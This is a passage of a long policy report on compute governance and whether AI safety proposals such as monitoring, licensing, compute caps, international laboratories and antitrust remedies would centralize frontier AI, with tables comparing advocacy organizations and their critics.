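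The largest laboratories have found other suppliers without a regulator's help. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had agreed to spend $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $38 billion with Amazon. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data center owned by its competitor SpaceXAI, according to Epoch AI. These arrangements weaken the claim that exclusive partnerships trap the leading laboratories, but they don't help a start-up that no cloud company is eager to have as a customer.

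### Whether public money flows back to the same companies

Vipra and Myers West warned in 2023 that NAIRR would probably have to sign contracts with the big cloud companies because chips were scarce. The program would then be paying the companies it was meant to make researchers independent of. NAIRR combines publicly funded machines with resources from more than 25 private partners. Those private resources can also create dependence, since a student who learns to program on Nvidia chips is likely to ask for them at work.

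The gigafactories involve far more money. Private owners will finance construction, and governments promise under the tender to buy computing time once a site opens, so the owners have a guaranteed customer. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that hyperscalers may also be major customers and may run their part of a site largely on their own terms. A project meant to reduce Europe's dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google could give them more European data centers. Most of the chips will also be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s computing capacity*.

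Once an Nvidia chip is in a European data center, the owner, not Nvidia, decides who uses it, and public authorities allocate their share of the computing time. The purchases would also hardly affect Nvidia's market position, because at current growth rates, 600,000 H100-equivalents will be less than 0.1% of the world's compute by the end of 2029.

The hyperscalers' role is a bigger problem, because it affects who controls the chips. If the public and one hyperscaler each have a third of a site, the owner may depend more on the hyperscaler's renewal than on the government's. The tender calls for bidders to submit a time-bound plan for finding other customers. A firm limit on any one customer's share would do more to reduce this dependence, though it might deter investors. Governments could also require software that runs on several companies' chips, so that they could switch chip suppliers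 at the next purchase.

### More developers and the problem of oversight

Supporters of a slowdown may object to spreading compute at all. Each additional frontier developer could intensify the race, as a new multinational laboratory could. Auditors would also have more companies to inspect, and twenty companies would find it harder than five to agree to limit research.

AI Now's analysis reverses the first part of this argument. Vipra and Myers West believe that concentration causes racing, because cloud companies rush out AI products to protect their lead and keep customers in their ecosystems. This is partly plausible, since an independent cloud company would earn the same rent from its chips whichever laboratory was ahead, and so would have less reason to hurry any of them. But the laboratories would still compete with one another, and easier access to chips would give them more rivals.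 The present race shows that a handful of companies is enough to produce one, but it isn't evidence that a larger number would race less.

The objection applies to some remedies much more than others. NAIRR and the British program can't produce a frontier developer, and the researchers they support may make oversight easier by finding flaws in models that companies have released. The gigafactories are meant for training frontier models, so they would add to the race if they succeeded. Equal access to private clouds could add more developers than any of these public projects, since it would apply to most of the world's chips.

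Public compute is fairly easy to combine with monitoring. The operator has to decide who gets time on the machines, so it already knows who its users are and roughly what they plan to do. The EU's June briefing called for security screening of gigafactory users, approval from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking for high-risk users from other countries, and a supervisory body of officials from the Commission and the governments that pay. California put CalCompute and reporting duties for frontier developers in the same law. An operator could also require a safety plan for any run above a certain size.

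Such rules would give officials some authority over research. A government that dislikes a university could find reasons to refuse it chips. Independent panels could make the decisions and publish their reasons, and a researcher who was turned away could still rent from a private cloud. That alternative protects researchers from the government, but it also means a regulator learns very little about the rest of the world's compute by monitoring public machines.

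Separating cloud companies from AI developers could improve monitoring of private machines. When Google trains Gemini in its own data centers, the cloud provider that a regulator would question about the run is also the developer. An independent cloud company would have less reason to hide what a customer was doing. Vipra and Myers West note that separation would also make clear which company was responsible for a model's safety. The number of laboratories could grow while the number of large data centers to inspect stayed the same.

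Equal-access and interoperability rules would need more care. A cloud company that must serve everyone can't turn away a suspicious customer, so the duty to serve would have to cover only customers who pass the same identity and safety checks. If customers can move easily between clouds, they can split a large project among several and stay below each one's reporting threshold. To detect this, regulators would have to combine the clouds' records, which would give one office a view of every large AI project in the country.

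## What the cases share, and whether monitoring leads to centralization

A regulator that combined every cloud company's records would know more about AI development than any government does now, but it would not own any chips or close any laboratories. Whether such a policy centralizes AI depends on what else the regulator is allowed to do. The table applies the four questions about custody, ability, authority and reversibility to all nine cases. Three cases have two rows each because they come in two versions with nearly opposite effects.

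The hyperscalers now hold most of the chips. No law limits the number of frontier developers, but AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* counted only six key companies in the market: Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Case | Who holds the chips | How many may train frontier models | Who can stop a run | How easily undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Present owners, with fewer buyers abroad | No limit at home | As now | Easily, by agency rule |
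| Training-compute thresholds | Present owners | No limit | As now | Easily, by amendment or repeal |
| Licensing | Present owners | As many as the agency approves | The agency | Easily, though rejected firms may have closed |
| Pacing rules | Present owners | No limit, but each does less research | The government, if a company exceeds its allowance | Easily |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Present owners, at monitored sites | None | The US or China | With difficulty, since a country that leaves must hand over or disable its large clusters |
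| Plan A | Companies, in licensed data centers | About ten by 2035, up to a shared ceiling | The US or China | Easily, but dangerously |
| International laboratory with a monopoly | The laboratory | One | Its member governments | With great difficulty |
| New multinational laboratory | Its members and partners | One more than now, if it catches up | The laboratory and its funders | Easily |
| Merger into a national project | The project or its suppliers | One | The government and the project's managers | With great difficulty |
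| Government shareholding | The same companies, partly state-owned | As many as now | Whoever controls the votes | By selling the shares |
| Public compute | Public bodies or private hosts | Possibly more than now | The operator, on public machines | Easily, by ending the funding |
| Antitrust remedies | Cloud companies, perhaps separated from laboratories | Possibly more than now | As now | Easily for access rules, with difficulty for breakups |

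Chip ownership is a poor guide to centralization. In the first six cases, the current owners would largely keep their chips, even under MIRI's treaty, which would end frontier training. The cases differ much more in who could stop a training run, from the developer to an agency to two rival governments.

How hard an arrangement is to undo depends mostly on whether competing developers survive it. Plan A is an exception. In a video about it, Rodriguez and Cox describe a process that stays reversible. But as Tom Davidson of Forethought warned, a collapse would be dangerous because of the chips companies had built by then.

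Training-compute thresholds are the clearest example of monitoring. A monopoly laboratory and a national merger are the clearest examples of centralization, and licensing is similar in that it centralizes authority. Public compute and antitrust remedies mostly work against centralization.

### Compute caps and other mixed cases

A compute cap goes far beyond monitoring because it bans training that is legal now. It does not put frontier development in fewer hands, because nobody may do it, but it does concentrate authority, since somebody has to decide who has broken the cap and what happens next.

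Who gains power under a compute cap depends more on the cap's exceptions than on its FLOP limit. Miotti's draft treaty and the proposal for a Multinational AGI Consortium suggest the same cap, but the treaty would halt frontier development, while the proposal would create a monopoly because one clause exempts the consortium. MIRI's draft falls between the two, since it allows exceptions that neither the United States nor China opposes.

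Export controls, pacing rules and Plan A are also mixed cases, because they restrict buyers or developers without requiring fewer frontier companies. Spreading authority among several people does not necessarily prevent centralization. Sastry and colleagues list control of large computing jobs by several parties, alongside a "CERN for AI", as an approach that could concentrate development.

### How monitoring could lead to centralization

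Some critics doubt that monitoring would stay separate from centralization. Even a policy that only monitors AI creates a register of chips, a staff of inspectors and a list of cloud customers, and a government that wanted to centralize AI would need all three. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that central control over access to compute could enable regulatory capture by leading companies, suppress academic and open-source research, and serve authoritarian governments.

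The argument that monitoring leads to centralization begins with the capacity that monitoring builds. A country that already kept an accurate chip register could skip most of the search for chips that MIRI's draft treaty requires. Some advocates of stronger controls openly want to build this capacity early. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and moving to the full treaty as political support grows. Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, favors "low-risk, reversible steps" now so that governments can act decisively later.

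Supporters of Plan A also expect a crisis. *Introducing Plan A* cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready shapes what follows. Sastry and colleagues observe that the rules against nuclear proliferation also developed through international crises rather than ahead of them.

A small example involves chatbot records rather than chips. In February 2026, a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier, and about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided against it. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI executives to discuss when the company should report users to the police. OpenAI was already monitoring its users, and the shooting created pressure to share the results with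 the state.

The last step is selective adoption. Plan A combines a ban on new open-weight models with a duty to publish research, so the public would lose access to new open models but gain access to research. Alexander concedes that a less idealistic government could pass the ban without the duty. He also doubts that publication would guarantee people a choice of AI. Foreign companies might use the research to build comparable models, but the US government could order them to block American users, and he says they always obey such orders.

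Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers it an advantage that Plan A would still work fairly well if governments adopted only part of it. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that verification and very strong transparency alone would help a lot. This is reassuring only if governments keep both. Verification is useful to a government whatever its aims, but publishing information mostly helps everyone else, so transparency is easier to drop.

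### The close-variant argument

A commenter on 1a3orn's critique of the AI Futures Project's plan generalized this worry. The commenter argued that every plan that avoids concentrating power has a close variant that differs only in favoring the people who carry it out, and that those people would choose the variant because they would always do better under it. For example, Plan A includes a promise to run some AI services without keeping customers' conversations, and the commenter asked why China would agree to the plan when it could have the same one without that promise. In the commenter's view, only a complete shutdown of AI development avoids the problem.

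This argument assumes only that governments have ordinary self-interest. But a shutdown also has a close variant, in which the governments enforcing it secretly keep a laboratory of their own. The present race has one too, in which a company could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and then keep them. The argument therefore can't show that Plan A is worse than the alternatives. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that there are degrees of concentration, and that several governments sharing power, some of them democratic, would be much better than one dictator. 1a3orn doubted that democracies other than the United States would have much say, because China would object to being outvoted.

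The close-variant argument also leaves out disagreement among the people carrying out a plan. The United States would like a version of Plan A that favored it, and China would resist that version. Their interests coincide when a variant harms somebody else, such as their own citizens or a smaller country. The argument therefore gives little reason to doubt the balance between the two governments, but it gives good reason to doubt promises of privacy, since neither government has much incentive to defend the privacy of the other's citizens.

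Some protections would be harder to drop than others. Competing companies would complain if a leading developer stopped publishing its methods, and nobody could withdraw the methods it had already published. But a promise not to keep records protects people only as long as the government honors it. Legislators could also tie the parts of a plan together so that, for example, a ban on open-weight models lapses if the duty to publish research lapses.

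### What governments can already do

Supporters of Plan A reply that governments already have strong legal powers over AI. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* adds that the executive branch can now block a model without showing the public whether it is more dangerous than its competitors. Compulsory publication would make an arbitrary decision easier to expose. US rules on chips have also grown steadily since 2022 without a grand plan.

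The concentration of compute supports this reply. A government that wanted to take over frontier AI would hardly need a register, because five companies own most of the chips and their headquarters are public knowledge. A register would be much more useful for reaching universities, start-ups and small cloud companies, so detailed monitoring poses a greater danger to them than to the largest laboratories.

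Legal power to obtain data is also different from direct access to it. A government that wants a company's records today normally has to ask for them, so someone outside the government knows about the request and may be able to challenge it in court. Equipment that lets officials read the data themselves removes that check. The reply works well for reports on training runs but badly for monitoring what customers ask a model.

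A weak state also has dangers. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI as capable as humans could push a society toward either a state that watches and controls everyone or one that loses its authority to private groups with powerful AI. So although Krier thinks Plan A gives governments too much power, he is not arguing that they should have none. A government that knew nothing about individual training runs might also halt all of them in a crisis because it couldn't tell which was dangerous.

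### Limits on scope, information and time

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute rules:

1. Leave small-scale AI and ordinary computing alone. In 2022, data center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a rule can cover them and spare nearly everything else.
2. Collect as little private information as possible. Future technology might tell a regulator only whether a computation obeyed the rules, which would take a single bit.
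3. Use compute controls only where prevention is justified, as with harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterward.
4. Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year, since they can become too strict as well as too loose.
5. Write safeguards into law. These include limits on what regulators may demand and from whom, public comment on new rules, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, internal watchdogs and public reports.

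Existing rules follow this advice unevenly. California's SB 53 includes some of these safeguards, while the Bureau of Industry and Security can change its chip rules without public comment.

Narrow rules also have gaps that officials may later want to close. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes identity checks that rely on information customers already give when they order computing power. The cloud company would not have to look at customers' code or data, but it would have trouble verifying what they did with the chips. If a customer deceived a regulator once, the regulator would have a reason to demand more access.

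Technological change also makes it harder to keep small-scale computing exempt. Sastry and colleagues accept that consumer hardware may become harder to distinguish from AI hardware, and say governments might then have to rely more on other tools. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Under the plan, if production of consumer hardware were on course to roughly double, governments might limit it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so they couldn't train AI. Alexander says nobody would need a license for a laptop, but these measures would still extend the rules from data centers to consumer goods.

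An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a power, though they may renew it. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made fourteen of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020.

Vitalik Buterin suggests agreeing before a crisis on the conditions that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. This would make it harder for officials to use an unrelated emergency as an excuse. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and how anyone could expect others to honor it, since people have ignored many earlier red lines.

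### Bank records and chemical plants

American bank reporting shows how a limited monitoring system can grow. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to a rule that banks report cash transactions above $10,000. The threshold stayed the same for more than fifty years while inflation cut its value by over four fifths, so the rule covered ever smaller transactions in real terms. In the 1990s banks also had to start reporting suspicious activity, and the Patriot Act later required them to verify new customers' identities. The courts did little to restrain the system, as the Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, did not protect customers' records at their banks.

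Alexander uses bank monitoring to show how ordinary chip monitoring would be, since his bank already has a record of who sold him a $9.99 sandwich. The history of bank monitoring also supports his critics, because it followed the sequence they fear, in which a system for collecting records is set up, a crisis occurs, and the powers are then widened.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has stayed much narrower. Governments declare plants that handle listed chemicals, and international inspectors visit them. Members did not add to the list of the most dangerous chemicals until 2019, after an attempted assassination with a nerve agent in England. Any member may request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another country, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. The US Supreme Court has also limited the use of the American law that implements the treaty.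 In 2014 it overturned the conviction under that law of a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's mailbox and door.

Such restraint can leave room for violations, as when Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues modeled their proposed short-notice inspections on the convention's and limit them to 20 a year in each country. The United States and China could raise that limit by agreeing between themselves.

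Bank reporting expanded partly because the records have so many uses, from collecting taxes to catching terrorists, and because one government could extend the rules alone. Information about chemical plants has fewer uses, and extending the chemical convention requires the cooperation of governments that want to protect their secrets. An international register of large data centers would resemble the convention, because it would cover few sites and their wealthy owners could defend themselves. Identity checks on cloud customers are closer to bank reporting, and the US government can extend them without asking any other country. Records of what people say to AI would be the hardest to confine to one purpose, because almost every police force and tax office could find a use for them.

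## What AI safety organizations propose

AI safety organizations agree that governments should know more about frontier AI but disagree about how far governments should restrict it. Some ask for better reporting and stricter chip controls, while others want a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Hardly any now argue for giving frontier development to a single laboratory.

### Reporting, supervision and chip controls

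The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research institute whose blog posts represent the writers' views, not its own. Those writers mostly favor closer oversight. In *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues told the US government that frontier models need specific regulation and that regulators need to see more of how companies develop them. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes later work on outside reviews of companies' safety frameworks and on regulatory supervision, the kind of continuous contact that bank examiners have with banks. Another report proposed a flexible British regulator for advanced AI. "Frontier AI Regulation", whose first author was GovAI's Markus Anderljung, considered licenses for the riskiest models. All these ideas assume that private companies will continue to develop frontier AI.

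The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, recommends in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that developers regularly report how useful their models' written reasoning still is for oversight. IAPS also wants the US government to prohibit remote access to controlled chips, limit H200 exports and do more to stop smuggling. Its *Compute Policy* presents a design for checking the location of existing chips without giving up much privacy. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) lists denying advantages to America's adversaries as one of its aims. The chip measures would keep more of the world's compute in American and allied hands but would not reduce the number of American developers.

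In 2025 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) recommended export controls, mandatory location checks for advanced chips, and a licensing and notification system for chips under export control. Such a license covers a shipment of hardware, so a developer that already has its chips would not need one to train a model. The recommendations draw on "Superintelligence Strategy", which the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote. The paper opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI.

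### Bans and limits that would apply to everyone

The Future of Life Institute has moved from proposing a temporary pause to proposing a conditional ban. In 2023 it asked for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and it later supported licensing AI in a joint letter with Encode Justice. Its 2025 statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. The statement makes no exception for a government or an international laboratory.

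The Future of Life Institute has also begun to treat concentrated power as a danger in itself. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, includes "Avoiding Concentration of Power" as one of five headings, although signatories agree only with the "spirit" of its principles. The institute's *AI Impact Summit Recommendations* (2026) suggests that countries test federated computing, in which several sites pool their capacity, and that each country be able to audit the AI systems used within its borders.

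*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), by one of the institute's founders, argues that humanity should not build AGI or superintelligence, and proposes global limits on the compute used to train and run models. It describes chips that could enforce licenses by performing a fixed amount of computation and then requiring new permission. If the increments are small, whoever issues the permissions can turn a model off by withholding the next one. A limit on everyone could therefore still concentrate authority in a single issuer, even if thousands of companies owned the chips.

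PauseAI, a campaign group, would give an international agency similar authority. The October 2024 version of its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) calls for a treaty under which the agency would have to approve deployments and all training runs above a certain size, such as 1 billion parameters (DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion). The proposal would also ban training general systems more powerful than GPT-4 unless their safety could be guaranteed. It defines these systems partly as those that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Even with a safety guarantee, PauseAI considers superintelligence "too powerful to be controlled by a single company or country". A newer version, published in April (PauseAI, 2026), includes a section on how to get to a treaty.

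The Existential Risk Observatory, another group that campaigns for a treaty, would let development continue with oversight. Its 2025 proposal would require audits of models, security and company governance above a compute threshold. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The rules would ideally cover military and government models too, so that a country could not escape them by nationalizing its laboratories.

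MIRI's draft treaty would stop frontier training everywhere. MIRI's researchers regard both a US national project and a world in which countries rely on threats of sabotage as unacceptable risks. Hendrycks expects something close to the second scenario and wants to make it more stable. The AI Futures Project would rather cap capabilities and raise the cap over time than impose a halt, and Plan A is meant to leave about ten companies near the frontier.

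Some groups that support a worldwide limit disagree about who should know how to build AI. PauseAI would consider banning the publication of much more efficient training methods, and MIRI would ban research into such methods. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish their methods. A publication ban could make the limit easier to enforce, but it would leave the knowledge with the companies and governments that already have it.

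### From an exclusive laboratory to a universal ban

ControlAI, a campaign group that works with lawmakers, shows the clearest change since 2023. Its leader, Andrea Miotti, was one of the three people who proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have a legal monopoly on advanced AI. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan he co-wrote, put more emphasis on stopping development. It aimed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, establish international institutions to keep the arrangement stable, and only then develop transformative AI under human control. The plan still included an international laboratory called GUARD. One commenter described the core idea as a variant of a Manhattan Project with "a ban on competitors".

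Another commenter thought the plan's rule against AI systems improving other AI systems would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to help. Someone defending the plan replied that the rule covered only "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimization, and would not affect most software. The commenter pointed out that this definition seems to include nearly all useful AI, including ChatGPT. He was right about the definition, and the rule would be even more disruptive now that AI does a growing share of the leading companies' research.

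ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief written after the 2024 Seoul AI summit, proposes three licenses. Developers would need one for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Cloud providers and data centers would need another if their chips could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, about the speed of 100 H100s. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need the third, but approval would be automatic if they did not significantly increase the model's abilities. The regulator could revoke licenses, delete AI systems and pursue criminal cases. The EU uses the same training threshold but does not require a license.

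By spring 2026, ControlAI's main demand was a ban on superintelligence that exempted no developer. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, want to ensure that superintelligence "is not built by any actor in the world". Under their proposal, countries could ban it on their own, but its precursors, such as large stocks of chips, would be regulated through agreements that took effect only once enough countries had joined. Countries that broke the rules could face export controls or sanctions, and others would have a right to defend themselves against a country that pursued superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would apply the same approach in Britain by banning superintelligence, restricting its precursors and taking a first step toward international negotiations.

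Leahy and Alfour oppose a US ban on new data centers. They argue that companies could respond by moving abroad or improving their algorithms, and that China would have no reason to stop. As evidence, they cite an estimate that training a model equal to GPT-2 once cost about $43,000 and now costs $73. Their argument is also a reason not to rely on compute thresholds for long, including the one in ControlAI's own licensing brief.

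A universal ban avoids the question of who should run the only legal laboratory, which the 2023 proposal left largely unanswered. However, ControlAI has not ruled out such a laboratory for later, and MIRI's treaty mentions a single monitored project as one way its halt could end. MIRI has cut its proposed governing council from 15 members to two.

### Exploring a project and endorsing one

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies four priorities and seven safety features for reducing the risks if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Someone who opposes such a project could still want it to have these features, so the paper is poor evidence that anyone in the field wants the project.

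Forethought's work is harder to classify. Its researchers Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging the Western laboratories would be bad, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a shared project among governments. Its introduction describes most of the series as work in progress on a line of research that Forethought does not plan to continue. One paper proposes that an international project limit only the most dangerous AI abilities, especially AI research, and promote useful ones such as forecasting. Another proposes that, instead of creating a joint laboratory, the United States pause frontier development for a month once AI crosses certain capability thresholds and invite other countries to draft treaties.

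In the main paper, Will MacAskill, a prominent researcher, tentatively calls an international project with at least a short monopoly the most desirable feasible option, after comparing it with an American government project, regulated companies and a project led by the United Nations. He worries that it could be bureaucratic, make bad decisions and concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. The summary of a later interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, describes the work as mainly a search for something safer than a US-only project, and not necessarily the ideal. MacAskill appears to have become less sure of his support since the paper.

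Exploratory work can also affect what governments do. MacAskill is more confident that someone should work out the details of an international project than that governments should adopt one, because a sudden event could make politicians want one quickly. A careful design would then make the project safer, but it would also give politicians a finished plan to adopt, so critics can reasonably examine the design even when its author has doubts.

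Research on concentrated power has grown within the field since 2023, when the best-known warnings came from critics such as Jeremy Howard. Forethought's papers are the most detailed examples. IAPS has published *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* alongside other work on the danger that AI will help a small group concentrate power. The AI Futures Project made spreading power one of Plan A's main aims.

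### How common each position is

| Organization | Reporting and monitoring | Licenses | Global limit | Exclusive project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | Researchers support it | Researchers explored them | None stated | None stated |
| IAPS | Supports | For chip exports | None stated | None stated |
| Center for AI Safety | Supports, especially for chips | For chip exports | None stated | Its director opposes a US one |
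| Future of Life Institute | Supports | Supported them in 2023 | Ban on superintelligence until conditions are met | Opposes concentrated power |
| ControlAI | Supports | For training, data centers and applications | Ban on superintelligence | Its leader proposed one in 2023 |
| PauseAI | Supports | International approval of training and deployment | Pause above GPT-4's level | Opposes control by one company or country |
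| MIRI | Supports | Approval of medium-sized training runs | Halt to frontier training | Opposes a US one |
| AI Futures Project | Supports | For chips and data centers | Rising ceiling | Wants several companies |
| Forethought | Part of MacAskill's draft treaty | Part of MacAskill's draft treaty | Only alongside a shared project | Researchers differ |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Supports | Audits above a threshold | Pause if risks become unacceptable | None stated |

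All ten organizations have published work that supports some kind of monitoring, and six want a worldwide limit or a way to impose one. Four have asked for governments or an agency to approve large training runs, counting the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. Only MacAskill's work at Forethought currently favors an exclusive project, and none of the ten has proposed that governments take ownership of the AI companies.

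These ten are prominent groups with detailed publications, so the counts don't measure what most AI safety researchers think. Several share funders and staff connections, which makes their agreement less impressive than agreement among unrelated organizations would be. An organization that has stated no view on nationalization may still have one. The table weights every group equally, although they influence policy in different ways. GovAI had 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025, and former participants in its programs went to the US Senate, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute that year. Their private views could matter more than anything GovAI publishes.

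### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI would have to obey the rules they propose, and so would their competitors. OpenAI asked for a licensing agency in 2023, and in 2025 it asked for rules that would not slow it down. In June 2026, OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* called for institutions that could evaluate frontier AI, monitor its progress and tell policymakers when they might need domestic safeguards or international coordination. The plan would also preempt state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had specified this preemption far more fully than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. If Congress enacted the preemption first, companies would be free of state rules before the federal ones worked.

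The Future of Life Institute has criticized a similar White House proposal. In March, its head of US policy called preemption without meaningful guardrails a "handout to Big Tech" (Jones, 2026, *Statement*).

Anthropic proposed a testing system modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. The FAA has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it, so a system that copied it closely would in effect require a license for each AI model. Anthropic also suggested a way for leading laboratories to slow or pause training together, under strict limitations, according to an account from Fudan University. Dario Amodei has since called for a speed limit on AI's self-improvement, so Anthropic now supports stronger restrictions than GovAI's researchers usually do. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI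 has asked for an exclusive national or international project, although OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested giving the government small stakes in the leading companies.

### Surveys of the field

No published survey appears to measure directly whether AI safety or governance researchers favor centralizing frontier AI. The closest is probably Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, from late 2022. The research group invited 229 people it thought knew the field, and 107 responded. It asked them for their overall plan for managing advanced AI and how they would feel about funding each of 53 goals. The announcement doesn't list the goals or the answers, which are in a separate document with a policy on sharing them. The survey predates GPT-4 and nearly all the proposals critics now argue about.

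In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues found overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society for practices such as outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities. A company can adopt these practices with or without competitors. A later survey by GovAI researchers found general agreement that several kinds of stakeholders should set the thresholds for advanced AI. They could do so together even if only one laboratory were developing it.

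The Council on Foreign Relations reports that more than 80% of the 350 foreign policy experts it surveyed expect AI governance to be fragmented by 2035. The experts were forecasting and did not say what they would prefer.

A useful survey would need separate questions about custody, ability and authority. For example, a PauseAI supporter might want one agency to approve all training but no company or country to control the result, and so could truthfully say they support or oppose "centralization".

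## Which proposals the critics are attacking

Critics who accuse AI safety advocates of centralizing AI are often attacking different proposals. Some object to licenses, others to a worldwide cap, and others to a company's lobbying.

The fifteen criticisms selected here were written from 2023 to 2026 and come from four groups of critics. Each argues against an identifiable proposal or accuses its supporters of bad faith. Open-source developers wrote three: Jeremy Howard's reply to "Frontier AI Regulation" and Vitalik Buterin's essays *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) and *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025). Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Séb Krier and Adam Thierer each wrote one as defenders of markets. Four are by writers on computer science and corporate power: Sara Hooker's paper on thresholds, an essay by Hanley and Rao, and two essays that the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan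 and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The last four come from AI safety organizations and forums. The selection favors prominent pieces with a clear target, so the counts don't measure how common each objection is among critics in general.

| Critic | What the critic attacks | Main target |
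|---|---|---|
| Howard (2023) | Licenses for frontier models | Thresholds or licenses |
| Hooker (2024) | Compute thresholds in US and EU rules | Thresholds or licenses |
| Buterin (2025) | California's SB 1047 | Thresholds or licenses |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Licenses, export controls and bans on open-weight models | Thresholds or licenses |
| Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) | Licenses and limits on releasing models | Thresholds or licenses |
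| "Draconian measures" essay | Severe global controls on compute | Cap |
| Krier (2026) | Plan A | Cap |
| 1a3orn (2026) | Plan A | Cap |
| Buterin (2023) | The Multinational AGI Consortium | Exclusive project |
| Hadshar and Davidson (2024) | A merger of Western laboratories | Exclusive project |
| Thierer (2026) | Government control of AI companies | Exclusive project |
| Andreessen (2023) | A cartel under government protection | Motive |
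| Sacks (2025) | Anthropic's lobbying | Motive |
| Hanley and Rao (2026) | An antitrust exemption for pacing | Motive |
| A forum comment (2023) | Monitoring of chips and data centers | Monitoring |

Five of the criticisms mainly target thresholds or licenses. Caps, exclusive projects and companies' motives are each the main target of three, and monitoring is the main target of one. Including Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who also questioned companies' motives, would raise that count to five. These counts exclude AI Now's reports because they mostly criticize the power of large companies rather than safety proposals.

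Each piece is sorted by its main target, but Krier, 1a3orn, the "Draconian measures" essay and Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay also object to some form of monitoring. Including them would bring the number of pieces that object to monitoring to five.

Of the three attacks on an exclusive project, only Buterin's concerns a plan from AI safety advocates, the Multinational AGI Consortium. Most calls for an American project or for public ownership came from outside AI safety. Critics of licenses are attacking a more current proposal, since ControlAI and PauseAI both want an authority to approve large training runs.

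### Narayanan and Kapoor on restricting access

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did, and doubt that it will suddenly become an uncontrollable superintelligence. They oppose nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit how many people or organizations can obtain powerful AI. Their examples are export controls, licenses to build or distribute models, and bans on open-weight models.

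They argue first that such limits won't hold. Many organizations publish their code, data and training methods, while better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep reducing the cost of a given capability. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. Governments would therefore need increasingly harsh measures to keep the same capability out of reach.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that limits would make society more fragile even while they worked. With fewer developers, many applications would depend on the same model, and an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit all of them. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Microsoft Windows. A government that relied on restricting access would also have few other defenses if someone stole a model's weights. Only researchers at the few remaining companies would have the deep access that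 safety research needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. For example, governments can restrict access to dangerous materials, which hinders bioterrorists whether or not they use AI. Governments can also help hospitals and schools defend against hackers by finding weaknesses in their systems. Like many AI safety organizations, Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency rules for developers, mandatory reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers.

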